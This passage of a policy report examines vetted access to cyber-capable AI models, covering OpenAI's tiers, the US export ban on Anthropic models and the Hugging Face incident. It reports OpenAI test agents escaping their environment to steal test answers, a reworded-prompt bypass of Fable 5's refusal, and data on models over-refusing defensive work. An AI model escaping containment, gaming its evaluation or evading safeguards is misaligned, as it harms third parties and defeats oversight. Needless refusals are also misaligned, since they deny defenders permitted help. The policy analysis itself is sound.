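OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. If suspicious activity passes a set threshold, it may temporarily revoke access to its models. This monitoring lets the company see its customers' work, which caused a dispute in the autumn. OpenAI told Blue members that it would soon use data from their personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared that OpenAI would train on their methods and then compete with them. Matin, by then the company's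 safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

The clarification answers the complaint if OpenAI keeps to it. Researchers still have to trust OpenAI a good deal, because it sells its own security tools and they can't see what happens to the record of their work.

### Why individuals cannot apply for Red

In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations, but it now offers Red only to approved businesses and enterprises. OpenAI does not explain the change on its help pages, though it says that some individuals have Red access "as an exception" and that others cannot apply.

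The conditions for GPT-6 Cyber suggest a possible reason for refusing freelancers' applications. A company can restrict the model to fixed network addresses, give it only to named staff, and appoint an administrator who can revoke access. It could also lose its contract. A freelance tester working from home offers fewer of these controls. But that is a better reason to ask freelancers to meet extra conditions, such as working through a fixed address, than to refuse their applications. The exceptions show that OpenAI already considers some individuals safe enough.

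They are also hard to reconcile with the April statement. If people can get Red access without a public route, someone at OpenAI is deciding which individuals deserve it, and outsiders cannot know on what grounds.

OpenAI's rules put the lone bug bounty hunter who suspects a flaw in a retailer's web server in much the same position as Anthropic's do. With Blue, the hunter can get help understanding the flaw and, judging by the React example, perhaps a working exploit to try on a practice server. The hunter would probably need Red to get help testing the retailer's live site, even if the bounty rules allow the test.

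O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, raises a related worry that large companies get a head start on securing their own systems, while the volunteers who maintain the underlying open-source code are left to deal with whatever flaws the new tools find. This is largely right about access to Red, but it leaves out other help that OpenAI gives maintainers. By April the company had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. Scanning finds flaws without giving anyone an attack tool, although the maintainers still have to fix them.

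### The accounts that lost access in August

Around 19 August, nine days after Blue and Red launched, people who had passed OpenAI's checks found they had lost access. One user in the forum thread had had access for more than a month, and another for a single day. Several said they had received no warning. The page that used to show their approval now prompted them to start verification again.

A notice in the thread, apparently from OpenAI staff, blamed a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users" and told them to look for an email asking them to reverify their Blue access. Five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access, according to a summary in SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI told one of them that it was "an issue on our end".

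OpenAI gave no total in the notice or its later apology. The forum thread contains more than a dozen posts describing the problem, but some people posted more than once and others may have complained only to support. The number affected was therefore at least five, probably more, and possibly far more.

SentiSense concludes that OpenAI's decisions to revoke accounts and to pause some model training were separate, which fits what OpenAI has said. A deliberate purge looked plausible because both happened in the same week. OpenAI paused the training over security concerns, because it could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the Critical level.

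OpenAI apologises for this same episode on its help pages. It says it corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and emailed their owners to ask them to verify again. "This was our error," the company adds. An earlier copy of the page, written before the original September deadline for security keys, includes the same apology.

It is less clear whether the error erased valid approvals or let through people who had not properly passed. In the second case, OpenAI removed them on purpose once it had fixed the error. The wording on the help page fits the second possibility slightly better, as does OpenAI's decision to make everyone reapply instead of restoring their accounts. OpenAI has not said publicly which happened. The difference matters to the people involved because in the first case they lost approval they had earned, while in the second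 they had never met the standard and nobody had told them.

Some forum users who tried to verify again reported that Persona accepted their ID but OpenAI's system still marked the attempt as failed, then blocked further attempts after the third. One user found that the system still listed their account as eligible but would not start the identity check.

The most detailed complaint is in another forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Its first poster lost access after holding it for more than a month. Support confirmed that a technical issue at OpenAI was the cause and advised the user to reapply. The user failed the new check, and support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify this account, and the user may have failed for a good reason. But it matches OpenAI's published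 policy, which did not guarantee that even people removed by mistake would regain access.

### No reasons and no appeal

OpenAI tells applicants who fail the identity check that its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. The verification page may offer another attempt. If it does not, a researcher can be left without access and without knowing whether the problem was a blurred photograph, a mismatched name or something more serious.

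Daybreak is unavailable in certain regions, so some people are excluded before any check. The help pages do not name these regions, and OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts there under its current requirements. A tester in one of them cannot get access, even with a client's written permission and an excellent record.

An approved user whose clearly defensive prompt is blocked can send OpenAI support the error message and a description of the task. OpenAI offers no way to dispute its refusal to approve a person, even though that decision affects everything the person might ask.

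Telling people exactly which check they failed would help fraudsters pass next time. Support staff who could approve people would also become targets, since talking an employee into bending the rules is a standard way to break into a company. These are reasons to keep some details secret and to withhold that power from ordinary support staff, but OpenAI could still let a small separate team reopen cases, or give an answer as general as "we could not read your document". The case for refusing any human review is very weak when OpenAI already knows that its own system was at fault.

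### Automated checks or case-by-case review

The strongest argument for automated checks is that they treat unknown and famous researchers alike. OpenAI could not have expanded access to thousands of individuals if its staff had to read every application closely. Applicants also do not need to know anyone at the company, a clear improvement on the spring, when organisations were lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos.

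Automation also means one fault can shut out many people on the same day. This went badly in August, when nobody had the power to correct the result. A fairly simple remedy is for a company to let software make most decisions and have people review the disputed ones.

A thief with no criminal record can meet every condition for Blue by being over 18, paying for a subscription, owning a security key and showing a genuine ID. The ID check may still deter a thief who fears being caught, and it makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

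OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. Its scheme for individuals verifies the user's identity, but relies mostly on the user's legal promises and on monitoring to cover targets and authorisation.

In a new step, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that a tester sets. Eric Wallace, a researcher at the company, told reporters that the training included a simulation of the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The training should help an honest tester whose AI agent might otherwise move from the client's server to someone else's. It offers little protection against a liar, because the person who asks for the attack also sets the limits.

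A human reviewer could catch some liars by reading the contract for each job, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does so. OpenAI reviews an organisation once for Red, which can establish that it employs real testers and has a believable use for the model, but not that its future targets have agreed to be tested. The reviewer must also judge things like an applicant's value to the wider ecosystem, which brings back the discretion OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

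Software could do part of the job. Before helping with an attack, a developer could ask the user to place a code on the target server, which normally requires control of the server. A bank testing its own systems would pass in minutes, and a hired tester could ask the client to place the code. The bounty hunter would have more trouble because the retailer has given permission to strangers in general, without knowing who they are. The developer would have to check the target against the retailer's published bounty rules instead.

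## Hugging Face, July 2026: defenders refused during a break-in

Trusted access works best for defenders who apply before they need it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, tried to use leading hosted models to investigate a break-in, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. The company investigated on its own machines instead, using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier.

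### More than 17,000 logged events

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). When Hugging Face began investigating, it could see that the attacker was automated but didn't know whose it was.

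Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' log held more than 17,000 events. The company's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The security team had to work out which of these had done harm and which passwords and keys the attackers had taken, since a stolen key works until somebody cancels it. The agents had also split up and encrypted much of their code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after working out the encryption.

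Hugging Face first sent this material to commercial models. Their safeguards blocked both malware analysis and incident response, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both identify them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The attack itself came from OpenAI's models.

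GLM-5.2 decoded most of the hidden code and helped rebuild the timeline. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. That comparison is with conventional analysis, so it doesn't show how long the refusals delayed the work. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says switching models delayed the response, but neither it nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a figure for the delay.

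Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, writes in a post for the training organisation SANS that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered pieces of test code around, and even after the analysis the responders could not tell them from real malware.

Running the model in-house also meant that no attacker data or stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems. The company did not switch for this reason, since it had been willing to send its logs to an outside provider, but a hospital or a bank might switch for this reason alone. Vetting would not remove the concern about sending data to a provider and could make it worse, because Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data.

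### Why a responder looks like a thief

Requests made during incident response are especially hard to judge by their text. The responder has to paste in the attacker's commands and ask a model to decode them and work out what else they could reach. A second attacker who had obtained the same exploit might make the same request.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published nine days before the attack began, explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It had also just added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Hugging Face's logs would have been hard to classify even with a narrow margin, because they contained real attack code. Fable was supposed to pass blocked requests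 to Opus 4.8, but Hugging Face found that Opus refused as well.

Arguing with the model is unlikely to help. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 pieces of vulnerable software, asking them to find each flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a full exploit. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the seven closed models, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or an automatic switch to another model, rather than from the model itself.

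Saebo and colleagues also added explanations to a smaller set of requests, such as a claim to work on a security team or to be testing a client's system. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of the safe requests when given no explanation, but with only 37.0% to 50.7% when given one, depending on the explanation. An honest responder would therefore have done better to give Opus none. Explanations had the opposite and arguably worse effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, which refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an explanation and as few as 20.8% with one, so a liar would have gotten more help by giving one.

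### Applying in the middle of an emergency

A vetted account might have got Hugging Face past some of these blocks, but the company would have needed it before the attack. The agents carried out 44% of their actions on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's summary. If Hugging Face had applied that day and Anthropic had met its current two-day target for the lowest tier, approval would have arrived on Monday, when the security team cut the agents off. Some applicants report getting approval within a business day, according to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, but that would have been little help over a weekend.

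An organisation under attack is also poorly placed to apply for fewer restrictions on hacking. Its staff are busy and may not trust their own accounts. A reviewer should be suspicious of a sudden request from a company that may have an intruder in its systems, because the intruder could have sent it.

WWT, a technology services company, advises every company that defends software to get a verified account before its next incident. Lee thinks this is not enough, and writes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He wants security teams to test a capable open-weight model in advance, as Hugging Face also recommends. OpenAI's verification fault in August supports his view, since a responder relying on one of the accounts that lost access would have been no better off than Hugging Face.

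Lee's advice is expensive to follow. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and Cisco Talos points out that most organisations could not have made the same switch at short notice. They would need expensive hardware and people who know how to run it. Talos suggests cheaper arrangements, such as software that detects a refusal and sends the request to a smaller model under the organisation's own control. It also raises the possibility of an industry paying for one shared model. For a small company, a verified account is still the more realistic preparation, even though the developer can revoke it.

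### What the complaints establish

Researchers were complaining about Fable 5 a month before the break-in. In June the US government restricted the model after Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of their findings, said the researchers asked Fable to review some code for security issues, and it refused (quoted in Willison, 2026). They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that other people familiar with Amazon's concerns said those concerns centred on proofs of concept, which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws.

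This complaint is unusually well documented because Anthropic agrees with most of it. The company called the behaviour routine defensive work and found that every other model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Even so, it then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

Hugging Face's account of being refused is also fairly solid, because it is first-hand and the company had no obvious reason to invent the detail. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for the investigation when the two companies made contact. Other reports offer much less evidence. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, wrote in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his team had recently had "our own version" of the experience. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive,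 warned in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a provider might flag a responder's account during an incident, but he did not say that this had happened to his company.

No rate of wrongful refusal follows from any of this. People report the requests that a model blocked, and nobody in these accounts counted the ones that went through. Controlled tests do give rates, but they vary enormously with the task:

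- In the student contest that Campbell and colleagues studied, models from 2024 refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 18.9% of those about incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis.
- Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, had models investigate two attacks recorded in the logs of an old training exercise. Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 runs, Opus 4.8 in 2 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, although the researchers' OpenAI account had passed a basic identity check before some of the runs. On offensive challenges Fable refused all 117 runs and Sol refused 106.
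- In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests that the researchers classed as safe.

The second result suggests that hosted models don't refuse all requests to investigate attacks. The most likely explanation for the difference is that an agent in the exercise searched the logs and read selected entries, whereas Hugging Face submitted raw attack commands and code in bulk. If so, the classifier reacts mainly to attack code, and responders are most likely to trigger it during the part of the job where they most need help.

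In the third result, GPT-6 Astra was at the low end. It refused only 5 of the 430 requests to find a flaw, so nearly all the requests it wrongly refused were for low-risk proofs of concept. Opus 5.5 was at the high end. The published figures imply that it refused about half of the requests to find a flaw, work that Anthropic says any customer may do on their own code.

### Who pays for a refusal

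Delangue responded that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions", Soni and Singh reported for Reuters on 22 July 2026. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told them that rules which hold back legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models create "an asymmetric disadvantage". Campbell and colleagues had similarly argued in March that an attacker can pick a model without safeguards or remove them from a model that has them, while a defender's employer may allow only the hosted models that refuse.

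Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His company was more careful in its disclosure, writing that the refusals were "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

However, Soni and Singh also report that attackers in recent breaches got help from AI models by pretending to do defensive work. That is a good reason not to drop the safeguards for just anyone who claims to be in an emergency, but a weaker reason to block a task that a stranger can do elsewhere.

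In July, anyone with the right hardware could download the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and use it to decode captured malware, so a refusal by Claude barely hindered a well-equipped attacker but seriously hindered a defender without a local model. Refusing to write a new exploit does hinder attackers when only the best hosted models can write it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, told his followers that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Taken literally, his argument supports unblocking malware analysis while keeping the limits on such exploits. It does not support Delangue's demand for models without restrictions.

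Anthropic already accepts part of this reasoning. Its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) measures how far each one takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do. The company could apply the same test to what it blocks. It would have to reassess whenever a stronger open model came out, and some attackers would use the help to repair their malware, though they could have got that help from the open model.

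The break-in is poor evidence that attackers escape the rules. When Hugging Face wrote about the asymmetry, it did not know which model had been used, and it guessed that it was a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. The attack actually came from OpenAI running its best models with the safeguards turned down, which only a developer can do. Stricter vetting of customers would not have prevented it. OpenAI was deciding which outsiders could safely use its models for offensive work while it could not contain its own use of them.

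### What the companies changed

By 21 July OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access scheme and was encouraging other defenders to apply. OpenAI acted quickly, but its own models had caused the damage, and another victim could not count on the same attention. The Blue tier followed in August, and its recommended uses included malware analysis and incident response.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work. Its October rules allow both kinds of work in the lowest tier. It isn't clear how much the Hugging Face case influenced either company's changes. The changes do fit the advice Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, gave Soni and Singh at the time. Kothari recommended keeping the safeguards and varying what different users can do.

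Both schemes still favour defenders who applied before an attack. For everyone else, a developer could offer an emergency pass that lasts about a week. Applicants would prove that they control their organisation's web domain, which takes minutes. The pass would let them use the model to read and decode attack material, but not to write exploits. Some attackers would get a pass by faking an emergency, but it would give them roughly the help they could already get from GLM-5.2.

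## The US government, June 2026: the state decides who gets the models

A developer can widen access to its models only while its government allows it. On 12 June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later, Anthropic restored the less restricted of the two, but only for organisations that federal officials had approved. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model to about 20 customers, also with the government's approval.

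### From voluntary review to a ban

The government had started with a much milder measure, an executive order on AI security. President Trump planned to sign it on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

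Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special handling. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models. Officials had 60 days to work out the details, and the dispute with Anthropic began ten days into that period.

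Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Amazon's chief executive then told officials that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued its case to senior officials in a series of tense calls but did not persuade them, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

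At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

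Nationality is a poor test of who is a security professional, because it lets in an American thief and excludes a Canadian who maintains a widely used web server. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

### What the government feared

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials also told Anthropic about the bypass. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Bracy reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

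Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, in which officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic has the better evidence on this point, since weaker models could produce the same results. Officials may know things about foreign spies that they cannot publish. But as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

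The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks over limits on military use of its models broke down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Hostility may well have made officials less patient, but it doesn't explain why they also restricted OpenAI, with which they were on better terms. Their worry about cyber capabilities was therefore probably real.

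### The security leaders' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. About 80 people had signed by Sunday 14 June, and Axios later counted nearly 150. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency, and executives from companies such as Google and Adobe. The signatories also asked for an open and scientific process for judging AI risks in future.

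The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", since security teams used several others every day. They said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and concluded that the ban had taken "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

These claims are in tension. If other models are about as good, defenders lost little by switching to them, but if Anthropic's were much better, attackers had more to gain from them. The argument is strongest for Fable 5, whose safeguards were supposed to remove its special cyber abilities, and weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself calls more effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. But Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group of vetted partners, and the bypass involved Fable 5.

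Both companies later opened new tiers for defensive security work, so Stamos was too gloomy when he told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". The related fear that developers would make their models less useful to avoid punishment was more accurate. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic added the classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests. Katie Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

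### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick relied on export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. A separate regulation lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. It can do this by letter, without public consultation, and the requirement takes effect immediately.

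That regulation concerns particular countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including those from allied countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can partly copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version, which is also possible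 but laborious. Yet the department's rules do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein thought the legal theory was plausible, partly because export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, and those items can include software for cyberattacks. An exploit written by a model might count as such information. But that would be a reason to control particular outputs, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves.

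On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted it a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether it was lawful.

### Officials choose the customers

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. According to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), more than 100 American companies and institutions would get access, though it was unclear which ones. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

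Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it was the version with more safeguards. This follows the same reasoning as trusted access, since only approved organisations could use Mythos 5, while anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out on the same day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes its first users as a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean that OpenAI picked them and only showed officials the list. But O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials were approving them one by one. OpenAI had not named any of the customers.

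The government also did not publish any criteria. Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for Anthropic's trusted partners, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). A hospital or security firm left off the list could not tell whether it needed better security, a more important role or political connections to get on it.

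OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, other users and partners abroad. The company has a commercial interest in selling its models widely, and its objection also applies to some extent to its own rules, which still keep its dedicated cyber models from nearly all individual researchers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan draft law on AI, complained to the Associated Press that officials were deciding company by company who gets the models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

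### How the restrictions ended

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. The company also promised federal testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

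The Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide ban.

OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after CAISI had evaluated it. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The process was orderly compared with what happened to Anthropic, and Sol reached the public in less than two weeks.

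The government continued to influence which customers got access. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that companies now needed government approval, through a programme called Gold Eagle, to join Glasswing or Daybreak. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. After June, a developer had good reason to agree to a voluntary request. The rules Anthropic published in October gave the government a stated role only in the top tier.

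### Is the government a better judge?

A government may know that an apparently ordinary security firm works for a foreign intelligence service, which no ID check would reveal, and that knowledge would be very useful for choosing customers. But the publicly known warning in June came from Amazon, and the government responded by banning all foreigners. If officials had intelligence about particular users or countries, they could have written a narrower order. CAISI's technical testing was probably more useful, but a government can test models without choosing who uses them.

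There were also doubts about how much expertise the government still had. Axios noted that several cyber officials had recently left the White House and that the administration had sidelined CISA.

The government was less accountable in practice than in theory. Voters can remove a government, and courts can overrule it. Legion LegalTech could sue the Commerce Department, whereas a researcher whom Anthropic rejects has no appeal outside the company. But the public could read Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it. The executive order also creates no enforceable rights, so a bank left off a list of trusted partners could not use it to challenge the decision in court. Applicants can learn far more about what they have to prove from Anthropic's October rules.

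The government's clearest advantage is its power over every domestic developer. If Anthropic turns away a dangerous customer, OpenAI may still accept it, and only a government can bind both. Within two weeks, officials had got both companies to limit new models, which no professional body could have done. But they threatened one company with criminal and civil penalties and only asked the other. They also had no power over the Chinese developers whose open-weight models people could already download.

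A government can also look after defenders whom the labs might overlook. In his order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. These organisations have less to offer an AI company than a large security vendor does, so there is a good argument for the state to reserve some access for them, which it could do without approving access for everyone else.

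### Allied defenders

The ban treated allied defenders the same as adversaries. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July, but Quartz reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations could use Mythos 5. Glasswing's foreign members therefore had to wait longer than the approved American ones, although any foreign members that had the older Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it.

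Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey in England, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the United States can now withdraw it within days, even from allies. They see this mainly as a future danger, because attackers still get in mostly through basic failings such as unpatched systems. An 18-day gap was therefore unlikely to leave a well-run British hospital defenceless, but a longer one could matter much more as attackers get better models.

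Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries can afford to do the same with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access, models that run on a country's own hardware, and shared regional capacity, with open-weight models as a fallback. None of these is fully secure, since the United States could break a guarantee and China could stop its companies from releasing future models.

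Guarantees still seem worth seeking for a country such as Britain, because it would give up little to get them and they would at least oblige American officials to consider allies before issuing an order. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find other suppliers, even inferior ones, which gives the United States a reason to agree.

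In September the restrictions reportedly extended to AISI, the British institute that had tested Mythos Preview. The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, so the official may have meant only that American authorities must test each model first.

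Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared. If the report is right, the delay matters beyond Britain because it weakens one of the few outside checks on what the companies and the US government say about these models.

### Federal powers in December 2026

The government lifted the June controls without giving up the power it had claimed. The Commerce Department could send a similar letter about another model, and a developer would probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models were likely to cause concern.

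Trump's order gives officials softer influence, through early testing and a say in choosing partners. It also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution helps only after an attack.

The Remote Access Security Act would give future bans a clearer legal basis. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of items that already fall under export law, a power the department lacked or had never clearly had. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, and it was still pending at the end of June. The bill would not, however, help the department tell honest foreign testers from thieves.

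Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly written that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rasser (2026) adds in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies for the problems it finds.

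A sensible law would require officials to give their technical reasons in writing and set a deadline for a fix. It would also let vetted defenders keep their access in the meantime, unless those defenders were the source of the danger. Sacks's account suggests that officials asked for a fix first, but Anthropic disputed that there was anything serious to fix. CAISI could have tested the bypass and settled that dispute while vetted defenders kept using Mythos 5.

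## CREST, CHECK and OSCP: leaving the judgement to the profession

Banks and government departments had to decide whom to trust with attacks on their own systems long before AI models could carry out such attacks. Many of them rely on professional bodies, which examine testers, accredit firms and keep registers of recognised people. AI companies could likewise give access to their models to anyone those bodies approve. Anthropic accepts several professional credentials as evidence but decides for itself whom to approve.

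### OSCP: a day and a night of breaking in

OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) is a certification for individuals, run by the training company OffSec. Anyone may take the exam. According to OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, updated 2026), candidates get 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines on a simulated network while a proctor watches. Three machines stand alone, and candidates earn half the points on each for getting in and half for taking full control. The other three form a company network, where candidates start with an ordinary user's password, as if they had stolen it. They need 70 out of 100 points to pass.

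Candidates must fetch a particular file from each machine to prove they broke in. They then have another day to submit a report that would let a competent reader repeat the attacks. A tester who found the faulty web server would do much the same for a client. But OffSec provides every target, so candidates never have to establish who owns a machine or what the owner allows.

OffSec also bans AI chatbots from the OSCP exam because it counts them as outside help. This makes the certificate slightly odd evidence that someone should have access to an AI model, since it shows what they can do without one. It still has some value, because a tester who understands exploits is more likely to notice when one written by a model would crash the client's server.

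OffSec's *Train, certify & advance your career with hands-on learning* lists the OSCP exam at $1,699 alone, or $1,749 with 90 days of training. OSCP never expires. Since November 2024, people who pass have also received OSCP+, which lapses after three years unless they retake the exam, pass another qualifying exam or complete a continuing education programme, according to OffSec's announcement of the change.

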